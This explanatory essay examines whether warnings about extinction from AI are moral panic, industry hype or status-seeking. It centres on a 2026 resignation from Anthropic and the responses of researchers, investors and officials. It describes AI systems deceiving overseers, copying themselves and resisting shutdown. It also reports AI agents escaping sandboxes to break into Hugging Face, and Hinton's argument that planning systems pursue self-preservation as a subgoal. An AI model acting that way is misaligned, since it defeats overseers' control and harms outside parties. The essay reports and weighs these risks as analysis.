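# Is concern about advanced AI hype or moral panic? How AI researchers and technologists disagree

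## What it means to call AI warnings hype or moral panic

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence think future systems could kill much or all of humanity. Others in the field disagree, and a fair number call the warnings a panic over a new technology, a sales pitch, or a bid for importance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to such warnings, and Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. The argument stayed mostly among specialists for years, until a resignation in September 2026 brought it to a mass audience within about two days.

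### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model is trained on most of its data, first at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that his colleagues in the industry "earnestly believe" that what they are building could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and added that this was "not a marketing stunt".

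Coxon's argument was narrower than the slogans. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. He said researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a less careful competitor to move faster if they stopped. In his thread, much of which appears in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he also expressed some hope that "warning shots" such as that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had made it more realistic for American companies to agree on a slower pace. But he thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

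Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. In the post, which Axios reproduced in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track to".

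Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by 10 September (Forlini, 2026). Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made when he left Anthropic in February 2026, reached about a million people in its first 48 hours. This time, politicians reacted too. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development.

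Coxon had anticipated the suspicion that he was talking up his employer's product. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, though. In November, at Stanford University, he called that stake "blood money" and said he was keeping it because he liked money. After some days of ridicule, he promised its whole value to AI safety organisations (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026).

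The replies to the thread were of roughly four kinds:

- The alarm is justified. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk, according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.
- It is panic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put it down to "fear of data centers, fear of change", in remarks carried by The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026).
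- It is hype. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blamed an industry that cultivates the myth of its own special genius.
- It is self-interest. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" asked Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

Huang was talking about companies with cybersecurity products to sell, so his remark answers Coxon only indirectly. He had been blunter in July, when he called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense".

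### What safety advocates fear

Safety advocates, who believe that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe and press for action, have two main fears. The first is catastrophic misuse, in which someone uses a capable model to design a biological weapon or to attack power grids and other essential systems. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that people did not intend and cannot stop. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the usual scenario, in which a system deceives its overseers, copies itself elsewhere, and resists attempts to shut it down. Many advocates expect the danger to rise sharply once AI does most of the work of improving AI, because people may no longer understand what they are building. If developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, Christiano expects that "we will permanently lose control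 of it", and then most people could die. Researchers often estimate the probability of catastrophe, which they call p(doom). Hubinger's estimate of 10% is a personal judgement made under great uncertainty, with no past cases of superintelligence to calculate it from.

### Moral panic

The term "moral panic" owes its currency to the sociologist Stanley Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*. His case was the Mods and Rockers, two British youth groups whose skirmishes at seaside resorts in the early 1960s set off a reaction that he thought wildly out of scale. He describes a sequence, which Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, breaks into six stages:

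1. A condition, an event or a group of people comes to look like a threat to society's values and interests.
2. The mass media present it in a stylised and stereotyped way. Newspapers exaggerated what the Mods and Rockers had done, predicted worse to come, and made the bare word "Mod" into a sign of menace.
3. Editors, bishops, politicians "and other right-thinking people" man the moral barricades.
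4. Experts with recognised credentials pronounce their diagnoses and solutions.
5. The authorities work out ways of coping or, more often, fall back on ones they already have. In this case Parliament stiffened a drugs law that was already on its way through and added one on criminal damage.
6. The condition disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. When Cohen published his book, the Mods and Rockers had all but vanished from public attention.

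In the last stage the threat can still grow, which people who use "moral panic" to mean "false alarm" tend to overlook. In the introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen writes that calling something a moral panic implies that people have exaggerated its extent or importance, compared either with more reliable measurements or with more serious problems. It does not imply that the thing never happened or that the reaction is based on fantasy.

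Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, in a 1994 book also called *Moral Panics*, offered a checklist instead of a sequence. Critcher sets out its five criteria. Concern means heightened worry about a group's behaviour, which can be tracked through opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying. Hostility means that people come to treat the group as an enemy of respectable society. Consensus means at least some agreement, across society or in a definite part of it, that the threat is real and serious and that the group is to blame. Disproportion means that the alarm exceeds the actual harm, and its usual signs are inflated or invented statistics and a lack of interest in other dangers that are just as bad. Volatility means that the panic flares up and dies down quickly, though the same subject may come back later.

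An observer can check four of these criteria by watching the public. Disproportion is harder to check because it requires measuring the threat as well as the reaction, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda say that the whole concept depends on it. The American campaign over missing children in the 1980s is an example. It grew after a stranger abducted and murdered a boy, Adam Walsh, in Florida in 1981. Campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children vanished each year, and Congress passed two laws. From 1985 journalists began to challenge the credibility of the numbers, and attention faded. The murder and the parents' grief were real, but the figure of 1.5 million made the episode a panic, and someone had to check the figure to show that.

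Cohen's critics asked how anyone could establish disproportion in general, and by what right a sociologist decides how much worry is the correct amount. He conceded part of the point, since no scale exists on which to weigh symbolic or moral injury. But he thought many cases easy enough. Suppose, he wrote, that statistics show about 200 fake asylum seekers a year; then talk of a country "flooded" with them is out of proportion. That answer works because someone can count asylum claims. Human extinction has happened zero times, which settles very little about whether a new technology could cause it, so anyone who calls the AI warnings disproportionate has to argue about the technology. The volume of the alarm will not do the job. (Cohen did add that forecasts, too, are open to scrutiny. He did not think that only past events could be checked.)

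It is also unclear whether a scare about AI is a *moral* panic in Cohen's sense. He did not count the British scare over mad cow disease as one, because people argued about it as a technical risk. He thought this distinction would no longer hold if people came to see taking the risk as the real offence. The September warnings make both technical and moral claims. Hubinger's 10% is a technical estimate, while "gambling with our lives" accuses particular companies of doing wrong.

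### Technopanics and their cycle

A technopanic is a moral panic about a new technology. The media scholar Alice Marwick gave the word its academic definition in a 2008 article on the fear that sexual predators were using the social network MySpace to find children. By her definition, a technopanic concerns new media, treats young people's use of those media as a kind of sickness, and leads to attempts to control either the young people or the companies that make the product. Later writers have mostly dropped the focus on young people, which would exclude fear of superintelligence.

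In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben asks why such panics keep coming back. She recalls a 1941 study in which an American paediatrician concluded that more than half of the children she had examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. Hardly anyone worries about radio now. Orben describes a cycle of four stages. In the first, a new technology spreads, people notice that a group they already feel protective about (usually children) is using it heavily, and they blame it for whatever seems to be going wrong with that group. In the second, politicians take up the worry, which takes little effort and wins them attention, and hand the question to scientists. In the third, the scientists start almost from scratch, because their field has no theory that carries over from one technology to the next, and they ask about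 smartphones what their predecessors asked about television. In the fourth, the evidence comes in too slowly and is too ambiguous to guide policy, and attention moves on to a newer technology.

Orben argues that the cycle keeps anyone from finding out in time whether a new technology is harmful, not that new technologies are harmless. Her model only partly fits the AI dispute. It describes outsiders who worry about a product their children already use, while the loudest warnings of September 2026 came from people who build AI and were about versions of it that did not exist yet.

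### Hype and criti-hype

Hype means exaggerated claims about what a technology can or will do. Such claims are usually optimistic, like a company's before a product launch, but a prediction of human extinction could also count as hype. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, explained how in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. The critic accepts the seller's account of how powerful the product is but calls it dangerous instead of wonderful. For example, a firm may boast that its software can steer people's behaviour, and a critic may then warn the public about it, without either having checked whether the software works. Vinsel thought this did damage by drawing attention away from duller problems that already exist and towards dramatic future ones, which he called "wishful worries", a phrase he borrowed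 from another historian, David Brock.

Ball's essay in Prospect makes much the same argument about Coxon and Hubinger, although both are insiders and so closer to the seller than to the critic Vinsel describes. Ball thinks that those who promote AI and those who call it deadly differ less than they appear to, since "both ultimately proclaim the technology's awesome power". He quotes the linguist Emily Bender on how the news constructs expertise, with industry figures believed uncritically and sceptics given a sidebar. People who hold this view, here called hype critics, think that extinction warnings exaggerate the technology's power and distract from present harms. Ball criticises the framing of the debate rather than the probabilities. But the charge of criti-hype still depends on a claim about the technology, because repeating a seller's boast is a fault only if the boast is false. If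 a company says that its model can break into computer networks, and it can, a critic who repeats the claim is reporting a fact.

### Three different accusations

"Panic", "hype" and "status game" are different accusations that need different evidence, although in ordinary arguments about AI people use them almost interchangeably to dismiss warnings. Calling the warnings a panic means that the reaction exceeds the threat. Calling them hype means that the claims about the technology are false or inflated. Calling them a status game means that the speakers are driven by a wish for prestige, belonging or moral standing, whatever reasons they give.

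The view counts show how widely the first two can differ. Leike, Sharma and Coxon gave similar warnings, but Coxon's drew at least twenty times the audience of either of the others. If the warning was false in September, it was probably false in February as well, yet nobody would call the February reaction a panic. The public had largely changed in between. Lichtenberg points to the backlash against data centres, which turned into majority opposition during 2026, and to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so 150 million views are not evidence for or against Coxon's warning.

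A critic can also accept the worry but reject the reaction to it. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) calls anxiety about AI rational but describes the ten days of conversation that followed Coxon's post as "absurd and irresponsible". Sharp thus alleges panic without alleging hype. Hype without panic is at least as common, as when a start-up makes the nonsensical claim that its product will make doctors obsolete within the year and the public is not alarmed.

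Motive has even less to do with whether a warning is true. Coxon's unvested shares are decent evidence that he was not trying to raise Anthropic's valuation. They are no evidence against the suspicion that he wanted admiration, because giving up money in public is a well-known way to earn it. His OpenAI shares point the other way. Settling all of this would still not show whether people can keep control of a superintelligence. The same goes for the other side. Axios notes that Huang sells more chips as AI grows, but if that were enough to refute him, it would also be enough to refute any employee of a frontier company (one of the few that build the most capable models) who gives a warning. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, seems about right when he says Huang is "talking his own book" and is also a genuine techno-optimist. People often believe what it is in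 their financial interest to believe, which is a reason to check their claims more carefully than usual rather than dismiss them unchecked.

Critics who call AI warnings a panic tend to claim both that the reaction is out of proportion and that someone paid for it. PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026), a partisan attack on Coxon, approvingly quotes the physicist Andrew Côté, who holds that nearly every recent moral panic is "a politically funded operation". The sociologists Goode and Ben-Yehuda treat the two claims separately. They compare three explanations of where panics come from: widespread anxiety among ordinary people, deliberate manipulation by an elite, and agitation by interest groups in the middle ranks of society. They give the elite a marginal role and attribute the most effective panics to public anxiety and interest groups working together. Funding is therefore neither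 necessary for a panic nor proof of one. Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) makes a similar charge against the critics, arguing that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI. Johnston grants that well-funded groups also work hard to put AI risk before the public. Both claims could be true without changing the size of the risk.

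The charge of panic partly depends on the charge of hype, because judging whether alarm is out of proportion requires an estimate of the threat, which is what the argument about hype is over. If the hype critics are right and the dangerous systems are mostly salesmanship, then alarm about extinction is almost automatically out of proportion. If they are wrong, panic critics, who regard fear of advanced AI as a technopanic that threatens useful progress, can still say that the public or Congress has overreacted to a real danger, but they then have to say how large a reaction the danger deserves. The charge about motives doesn't similarly show whether the alarm is proportionate. It is still the easiest of the three to make, since anyone can look up who owns which shares, while hardly anyone can assess a training run. Cohen noticed the same tendency in older quarrels over risk. When experts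 disagree about whether a thing is dangerous, he wrote, discussion shifts from the danger to the character of the people making the claims and whether they have any right to make them. The discussion shifted this way with Coxon, who posted on Tuesday and was explaining his equity to a reporter on Wednesday.

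## The case that fear of AI is another technology panic

Critics who call fear of AI a panic spend a good deal of time on the character of the people who warn about it, but the best of them also argue about the technology. Their historical argument is that people have greeted almost every important invention with alarm that later looked foolish, and that AI is the latest case. Their technical argument comes mainly from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. The technical argument matters more, because a long run of false alarms is a reason to be suspicious of a new one but can't show what a new machine will do.

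### Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World"

The best-known statement of the panic critics' view is Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Andreessen is a venture capitalist whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had backed 18 AI start-ups the year before, according to TIME. He first argues that human intelligence improves nearly everything social scientists have measured, from health and income to lifespan, and that AI adds to that intelligence. With AI, he says, every child could have an endlessly patient tutor, every scientist could have a collaborator, and productivity would grow much faster. He concludes that developing AI is a moral obligation and that anything that slows it down therefore does harm.

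He then explains the fear of AI as a moral panic of the kind that, he says, every important technology has set off, from electric lighting to the internet. He grants that many good technologies have also had bad results, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. But he objects that panic inflates a concern that may be legitimate until people can no longer deal with the serious part. He adds that sincere reformers ("Baptists") give cover to companies that want protection from competitors ("Bootleggers").

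After that he goes through five fears:

1. AI will kill everyone. He calls this a category error, for reasons given below.
2. AI will ruin society with hate speech and misinformation. He thinks the cure is worse, because any system for restricting what AI may say will grow into general censorship, as he believes happened on social media.
3. AI will take all the jobs. This assumes that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. In his account machines lower prices, people spend what they save on other things, and the new demand creates new work.
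4. AI will make inequality crippling. The owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everybody, he replies, so competition drives the price down until everybody has it.
5. AI will help bad people do bad things. Andreessen agrees with this one. But hacking, terrorism and making bioweapons are already crimes, and defenders can use AI as well. He also thinks that only a totalitarian government could suppress something made of mathematics and code.

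On extinction, he argues that AI is code that people build, own and control, not a living thing that evolution has primed to fight for survival, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also calls the fear unscientific, asking what the testable hypothesis is and how anyone would know that danger was near. He questions the motives of those who warn of extinction and compares them to an apocalyptic cult. His greatest fear is that China will dominate AI, and he wants American companies, large and small, to build as fast as they can.

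Like Andreessen, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. But in hostile notes on Andreessen's essay, he complains that Andreessen mostly calls his opponents names. He also points out an inconsistency, since Andreessen describes the AI tutor as infinitely compassionate but elsewhere says AI is only code that wants nothing. Andreessen could reasonably reply that software can behave compassionately without feeling anything. By the same reasoning, software can behave as if it were pursuing a goal without wanting anything, as a chess program does when it beats people. So whether AI is alive has little bearing on whether it is dangerous. Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is a much better point, although he doesn't say what observation would change his own mind.

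### Threat inflation and the Tech Panic Cycle

Ten years before Andreessen's essay, Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, explained how such panics work. His 2013 law review article on technopanics begins with the fear appeal, an argument that describes a frightening outcome, claims that a technology will cause it, and concludes that the technology must be stopped. The frightening outcome usually distracts the audience from examining its link to the technology. Thierer also borrowed the term "threat inflation" from political scientists who study how governments exaggerate foreign dangers. It means that elites create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. He gave several reasons why people are susceptible to this: bad news sells, the past looks better in hindsight, and most of us think others are more gullible than we are.

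Thierer mainly opposed the policy that follows from such fear, a precautionary principle under which developers may not release a technology until they have shown that it is safe. He described four responses to a new technology, from most to least restrictive: prohibition, regulation in advance, resilience and adaptation. He preferred to start with the least restrictive because he thought people mostly learn to handle a technology by living with it.

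Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, apply the idea of a technopanic to AI. They grant that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics argue calmly. They object to scare tactics and list some signs of them: religious language about godlike machines and end times, constant references to *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and no discussion of those controls' drawbacks. Their main example is a 2023 essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing safety advocate, who called for an international ban on large training runs, which governments would enforce by bombing a data centre if necessary.

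Any proposal can fairly be criticized for not mentioning its costs. The other signs mostly describe a style of argument. Someone with good evidence that a technology could kill everyone would presumably also call for sweeping controls, and might well sound apocalyptic. The definition of a technopanic that Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors take from Thierer's article has a similar problem. It refers only to an intense response to a technology, so it would cover an intense response to a real danger. The concept of "threat inflation" avoids this problem, but nobody can show that a threat is inflated, or that a response is disproportionate, without first estimating the threat.

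A month before Andreessen's essay, two analysts at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes new restrictions on technology, had published a model of how these fears rise and fall. Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, describe a "Tech Panic Cycle" of four stages:

- Trusting Beginnings. Only inventors and specialists know the technology, and fear is low. Then alarmists, some of whom raise money by finding things to be alarmed about, start to warn of imaginary harms.
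- Rising Panic. Politicians repeat the fears, threatened industries encourage them, and journalists compete for the most outrageous version, until the panic reaches a "height of hysteria".
- Deflating Fears. People use the technology and see that most of the predictions were wrong. Scandals still cause small panics.
- Moving On. The technology is ordinary, the old fears are a joke, and the alarmists have found something newer.

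Amy Orben's cycle of technology panics leaves open whether a given technology did any harm. Grady and Castro assume in advance that it did not, because in the last stage of their cycle "the tech apocalypse never arrives". They base this on printed books, recorded sound and film, none of which could plausibly have killed large numbers of people.

In May 2023 Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the stage of rising panic and asked legislators to hold off until the hysteria passed. Three and a half years later, chatbots are everyday tools and the fear has grown. This is consistent with their cycle, which has no timetable and may not have peaked yet. But in their account the alarm over printed books ran from Coleridge in 1817 into the early twentieth century, so a legislator who took their advice would have no idea how long to wait.

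### The panic critics in 2025 and 2026

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until May 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. His view is milder than Andreessen's. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, quotes him as saying in May 2025 that superintelligence beyond human control and widespread job loss were "legitimate things to worry about", though he thought people were hyping them beyond what the evidence supported. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, he said "I think this is becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, and blamed politicians who benefit from fear before an election. He thinks the risks are manageable and that companies are responsible for managing them: "If you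 can't control it, then don't do it."

Many safety advocates would agree with that last sentence. Coxon left because he thought the companies couldn't control the technology and were going ahead anyway. Sacks has also said that his biggest worry is a company training a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, which he called "a recipe for Frankenstein". He was attacking Anthropic's way of training Claude, not AI in general, but he was still describing a fear of losing control, which makes no sense if AI is like a toaster.

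Andreessen now sits on the same council. *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) summarises a conversation at a Washington think tank in June 2026, in which he said that many of the biggest barriers to progress were institutional: regulation, policy and infrastructure. That spring he had called stories about AI job losses "all fake" and predicted a jobs boom. Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*, a hostile report, also describes a podcast on which he imagined programmers overseeing thousands of bots. His optimism depends on AI becoming extremely capable, so he can't answer fears about AI by saying that the technology doesn't work.

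Shyam Sankar, technology chief of the defence software company Palantir, said that predictions of extinction have "no rooting in a technical reality" and date from the early 2000s, before today's systems existed. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) adds that fraud, deepfakes and hacking are real problems, which existing laws can often handle. At a San Francisco conference the same week, Nvidia's Jensen Huang advised the industry to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

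### The technical case

For years, most people remembered the technical case by a joke Andrew Ng made in 2015. Ng, who had helped found Google's main AI research team and was then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that it was too early to worry, since nobody had even landed on Mars yet.

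Ng later defended the same conclusion on other grounds. In 2023 he accused large companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source software. He also tried to get GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to set off a pretend nuclear war as a way of cutting carbon emissions, and reported that it never did. This was reassuring about GPT-4, though the trap was so crude that the model could easily have recognised it. In 2024 he argued that governments should regulate applications instead of the underlying technology, as they would with an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. In 2025 he was still calling human-level AI overhyped.

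LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded the company AMI Labs, makes a fuller argument, which begins with the claim that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In lectures from 2023, he argued that errors must pile up because these models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose that each token has a small probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and that the answer can never recover. An answer of *n* tokens is then right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that errors are permanent has become much less realistic, because models now check their work, go back, and run code to test it.

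LeCun's broader objection is that text captures little of the world, so a system that has learned mainly from text does not understand physical surroundings well enough to predict what will happen next or what its own actions will do. AMI Labs is building "world models" that are meant to learn to make these predictions. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that LeCun expects them to take over the leading role from language models. In May 2026 remarks reported in Capacity's *Don’t listen to CEOs*, he said AI was "still not very good at reasoning" and recalled how often researchers had expected human-level machines too soon. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that at an event in Seoul that October, he made exceptions for mathematics and software development but said that today's AI otherwise replays knowledge people have already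 accumulated.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay for Scientific American, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In their view, people compete for rank because they descend from social primates for whom rank meant food and mates. Evolution supplied that drive separately from intelligence, so an engineer who builds an intelligent machine doesn't need to add it. LeCun often says that even among people, the cleverest are seldom the ones who most want power.

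LeCun regards AI safety as ordinary engineering, in which people make systems safer step by step as they build them. In Seoul he said that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft. He also said that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over.

LeCun applied this to the summer's incidents in an interview with Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped their sandboxes (closed testing environments) and broken into Hugging Face. LeCun had "zero concerns" about such cases because he thought they were "totally preventable". The agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", he said, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. Forlini notes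 that an OpenAI safety researcher had said much the same that week, but as one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world".

### What the critics think overreaction would cost

If the danger is small, acting on the fear could do more damage than the technology. Lost benefits, such as a medicine that was never developed, are easy to overlook. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that frightening rhetoric can lead legislators to adopt strict rules that discourage or stop useful work. Sacks makes the same objection to a proposed body that would test models before their release. He calls it a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices notorious for their queues, and expects China to win while American models wait to be tested.

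Open-source AI has the most to lose. A company that sells access to a model can monitor how customers use it and cut them off, but a developer who has published a model for download can't withdraw it. A rule that holds developers responsible for what others do with their models therefore comes close to forbidding publication. Start-ups and university groups also can't afford the testing that a frontier company can. LeCun warned in 2023 that if the fear campaigns succeeded, a handful of companies would end up controlling AI, and De Agostini reports that he worries more about regulatory capture than about extinction. Research would suffer too, because companies that regard their methods as dangerous have a respectable reason to stop publishing them, and outsiders, including safety researchers, can then no longer check the work.

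The fear may also hurt people directly. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun says a small proportion of high-school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. The investor Gavin Baker blames the warnings of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for part of the backlash against data centres. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026), Amodei disagrees. He says he discusses benefits and risks about equally, and that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the tech industry because they always suspect a new scheme to cheat them. He adds that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

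These drawbacks are real, but they depend on the rule. A testing requirement for a few of the most expensive models would not affect a student's project. Andreessen's demand that open-source AI face no regulatory barriers "whatsoever" is also hard to reconcile with his fifth point, since bad people can download an open model too.

### The reply, and what depends on the pace of progress

The best answer to LeCun's point about domination is that AI could be dangerous without wanting to dominate. *Why AI may not save the world*, a reply to Andreessen on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI could develop goals nobody coded into it, but it relies heavily on a list of famous people who think so. Hinton's argument, in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, rests on fewer assumptions. He says that present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal people give them, and that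 a system "may derive subgoals", or intermediate steps, some of which could lead it to get rid of people. Almost any long task goes better if the system keeps running, has more computing power and nobody interferes with it, so a system that plans well may seek these things even if it has none of a primate's interest in rank.

LeCun's explanation of the Hugging Face break-in fits this rather well. If the agents were doing exactly what they had been asked to do, they broke into another company as a means to that goal, and nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do that. People did stop them, so it was not a full loss of control. LeCun would answer that engineers can build limits into a system along with its goals. Perhaps they can, but the leaks were preventable in July too, and one of the best-funded companies in the field did not prevent them.

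The comparison with jets has a similar difficulty. Aircraft became safe because engineers could study crashes, and because regulators certify each design before it carries passengers and ground it when something goes wrong. LeCun's own condition was that AI have proper safety standards. Sacks agrees with LeCun that the fear is overblown, but he objects to Amodei's proposals because they would amount to an aviation regulator for AI, which is the kind of institution LeCun's comparison depends on.

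Some of the panic critics' arguments would hold however far AI progresses. If intelligence brings no wish to dominate, that is true of a system of any ability, and software will not come alive by getting better at its job. Hinton's argument is an objection to these claims whether progress is fast or slow. LeCun's remark in Seoul that AI is not clever enough to control humanity describes the present, so it is reassuring about the future only if progress stalls. LeCun's claim about language models requires only that one method stall. He expects another method to succeed and is trying to build it, so if he is right about language models, more capable AI would only be delayed, and the case against fear would then depend on the critics' other arguments.

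The engineering argument also works without a stall in AI progress, but only if progress is gradual enough for failures to stay small and for people to fix each one before the next arrives. Safety advocates expect progress to speed up sharply once AI does most of the work of improving AI. That work is largely mathematics and software development, the two fields LeCun now excludes when he describes what AI cannot do.

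## The case that extinction warnings are industry hype

The panic critics and the hype critics both dismiss the risk of extinction, but for conflicting reasons. Marc Andreessen, a panic critic, expects extremely capable machines and thinks they will be benign. The hype critics doubt that the machines are anywhere near that capable, and they think his optimism and the fear he complains about both serve to advertise AI. Most panic critics also expect AI to do a great deal of good and want governments to regulate it lightly, whereas the hype critics think it is already doing damage and want it regulated.

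The fullest statement of this view is *The AI Con*, a 2025 book by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. Nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) published *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, a reading list for worried friends and relatives. They quote the book's central image of "Doomers" and boosters as "two sides of the same coin". They say both groups believe that AI is inevitable, that it will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will turn out well if people make the right choices. They call the evidence for the catastrophic scenarios thin or even nonexistent.

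This describes some people at the frontier companies better than it describes safety advocates in general. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told CNN in September 2026 that he thinks the death of everyone on Earth is the most likely outcome. In the same story, which Scripps News carried, the forecaster Thomas Larsen said superintelligence would arrive "unless we take deliberate steps to stop it". Neither man sounds as if he expects a good outcome, though Larsen clearly thinks people can still prevent a bad one. Both share the boosters' belief that AI will become very powerful, and most of the hype critics' case is about that belief.

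### Who counts as an expert

In an October 2026 essay in *Prospect*, Philip Ball complains that reporters hardly asked what qualified Coxon and Evan Hubinger to predict the end of humanity, instead assuming that the people who make a technology know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks a century of stories about rebellious machines, from the 1920 play *RUR* to *The Terminator*, had prepared audiences to react this way. He quotes Bender, who wants "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the power of the technology companies.

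The sceptics have a point. Forecasting extinction requires at least an understanding of what future AI systems will be able to do, and of disease, war, supply chains and how governments behave in an emergency. Coxon knows something about future systems after three years of training models, but he is a layman on the other subjects. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told CNN that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons. But a linguist or a historian has no special knowledge of what next year's models will do, so consulting a wider range of experts doesn't by itself favour the sceptics.

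Some critics are also careless about what the insiders said. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, writes that Coxon expects software to gain "full human-level awareness", and answers that no evidence suggests it is about to. But Coxon's thread was about AI that improves itself. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that Hubinger also worries about superintelligence arising from self-improvement. An AI could presumably improve itself without being aware of anything.

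### What the warnings assume about the technology

The hype critics' picture of language models draws heavily on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that Bender wrote with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over it. The paper describes a language model as a system that strings words together based on how they tend to combine in its training text, without reference to what they mean. Readers supply the meaning themselves, and then easily imagine a mind behind the words. If that is right, people who warn that an AI will scheme against its makers are also imagining a mind that isn't there.

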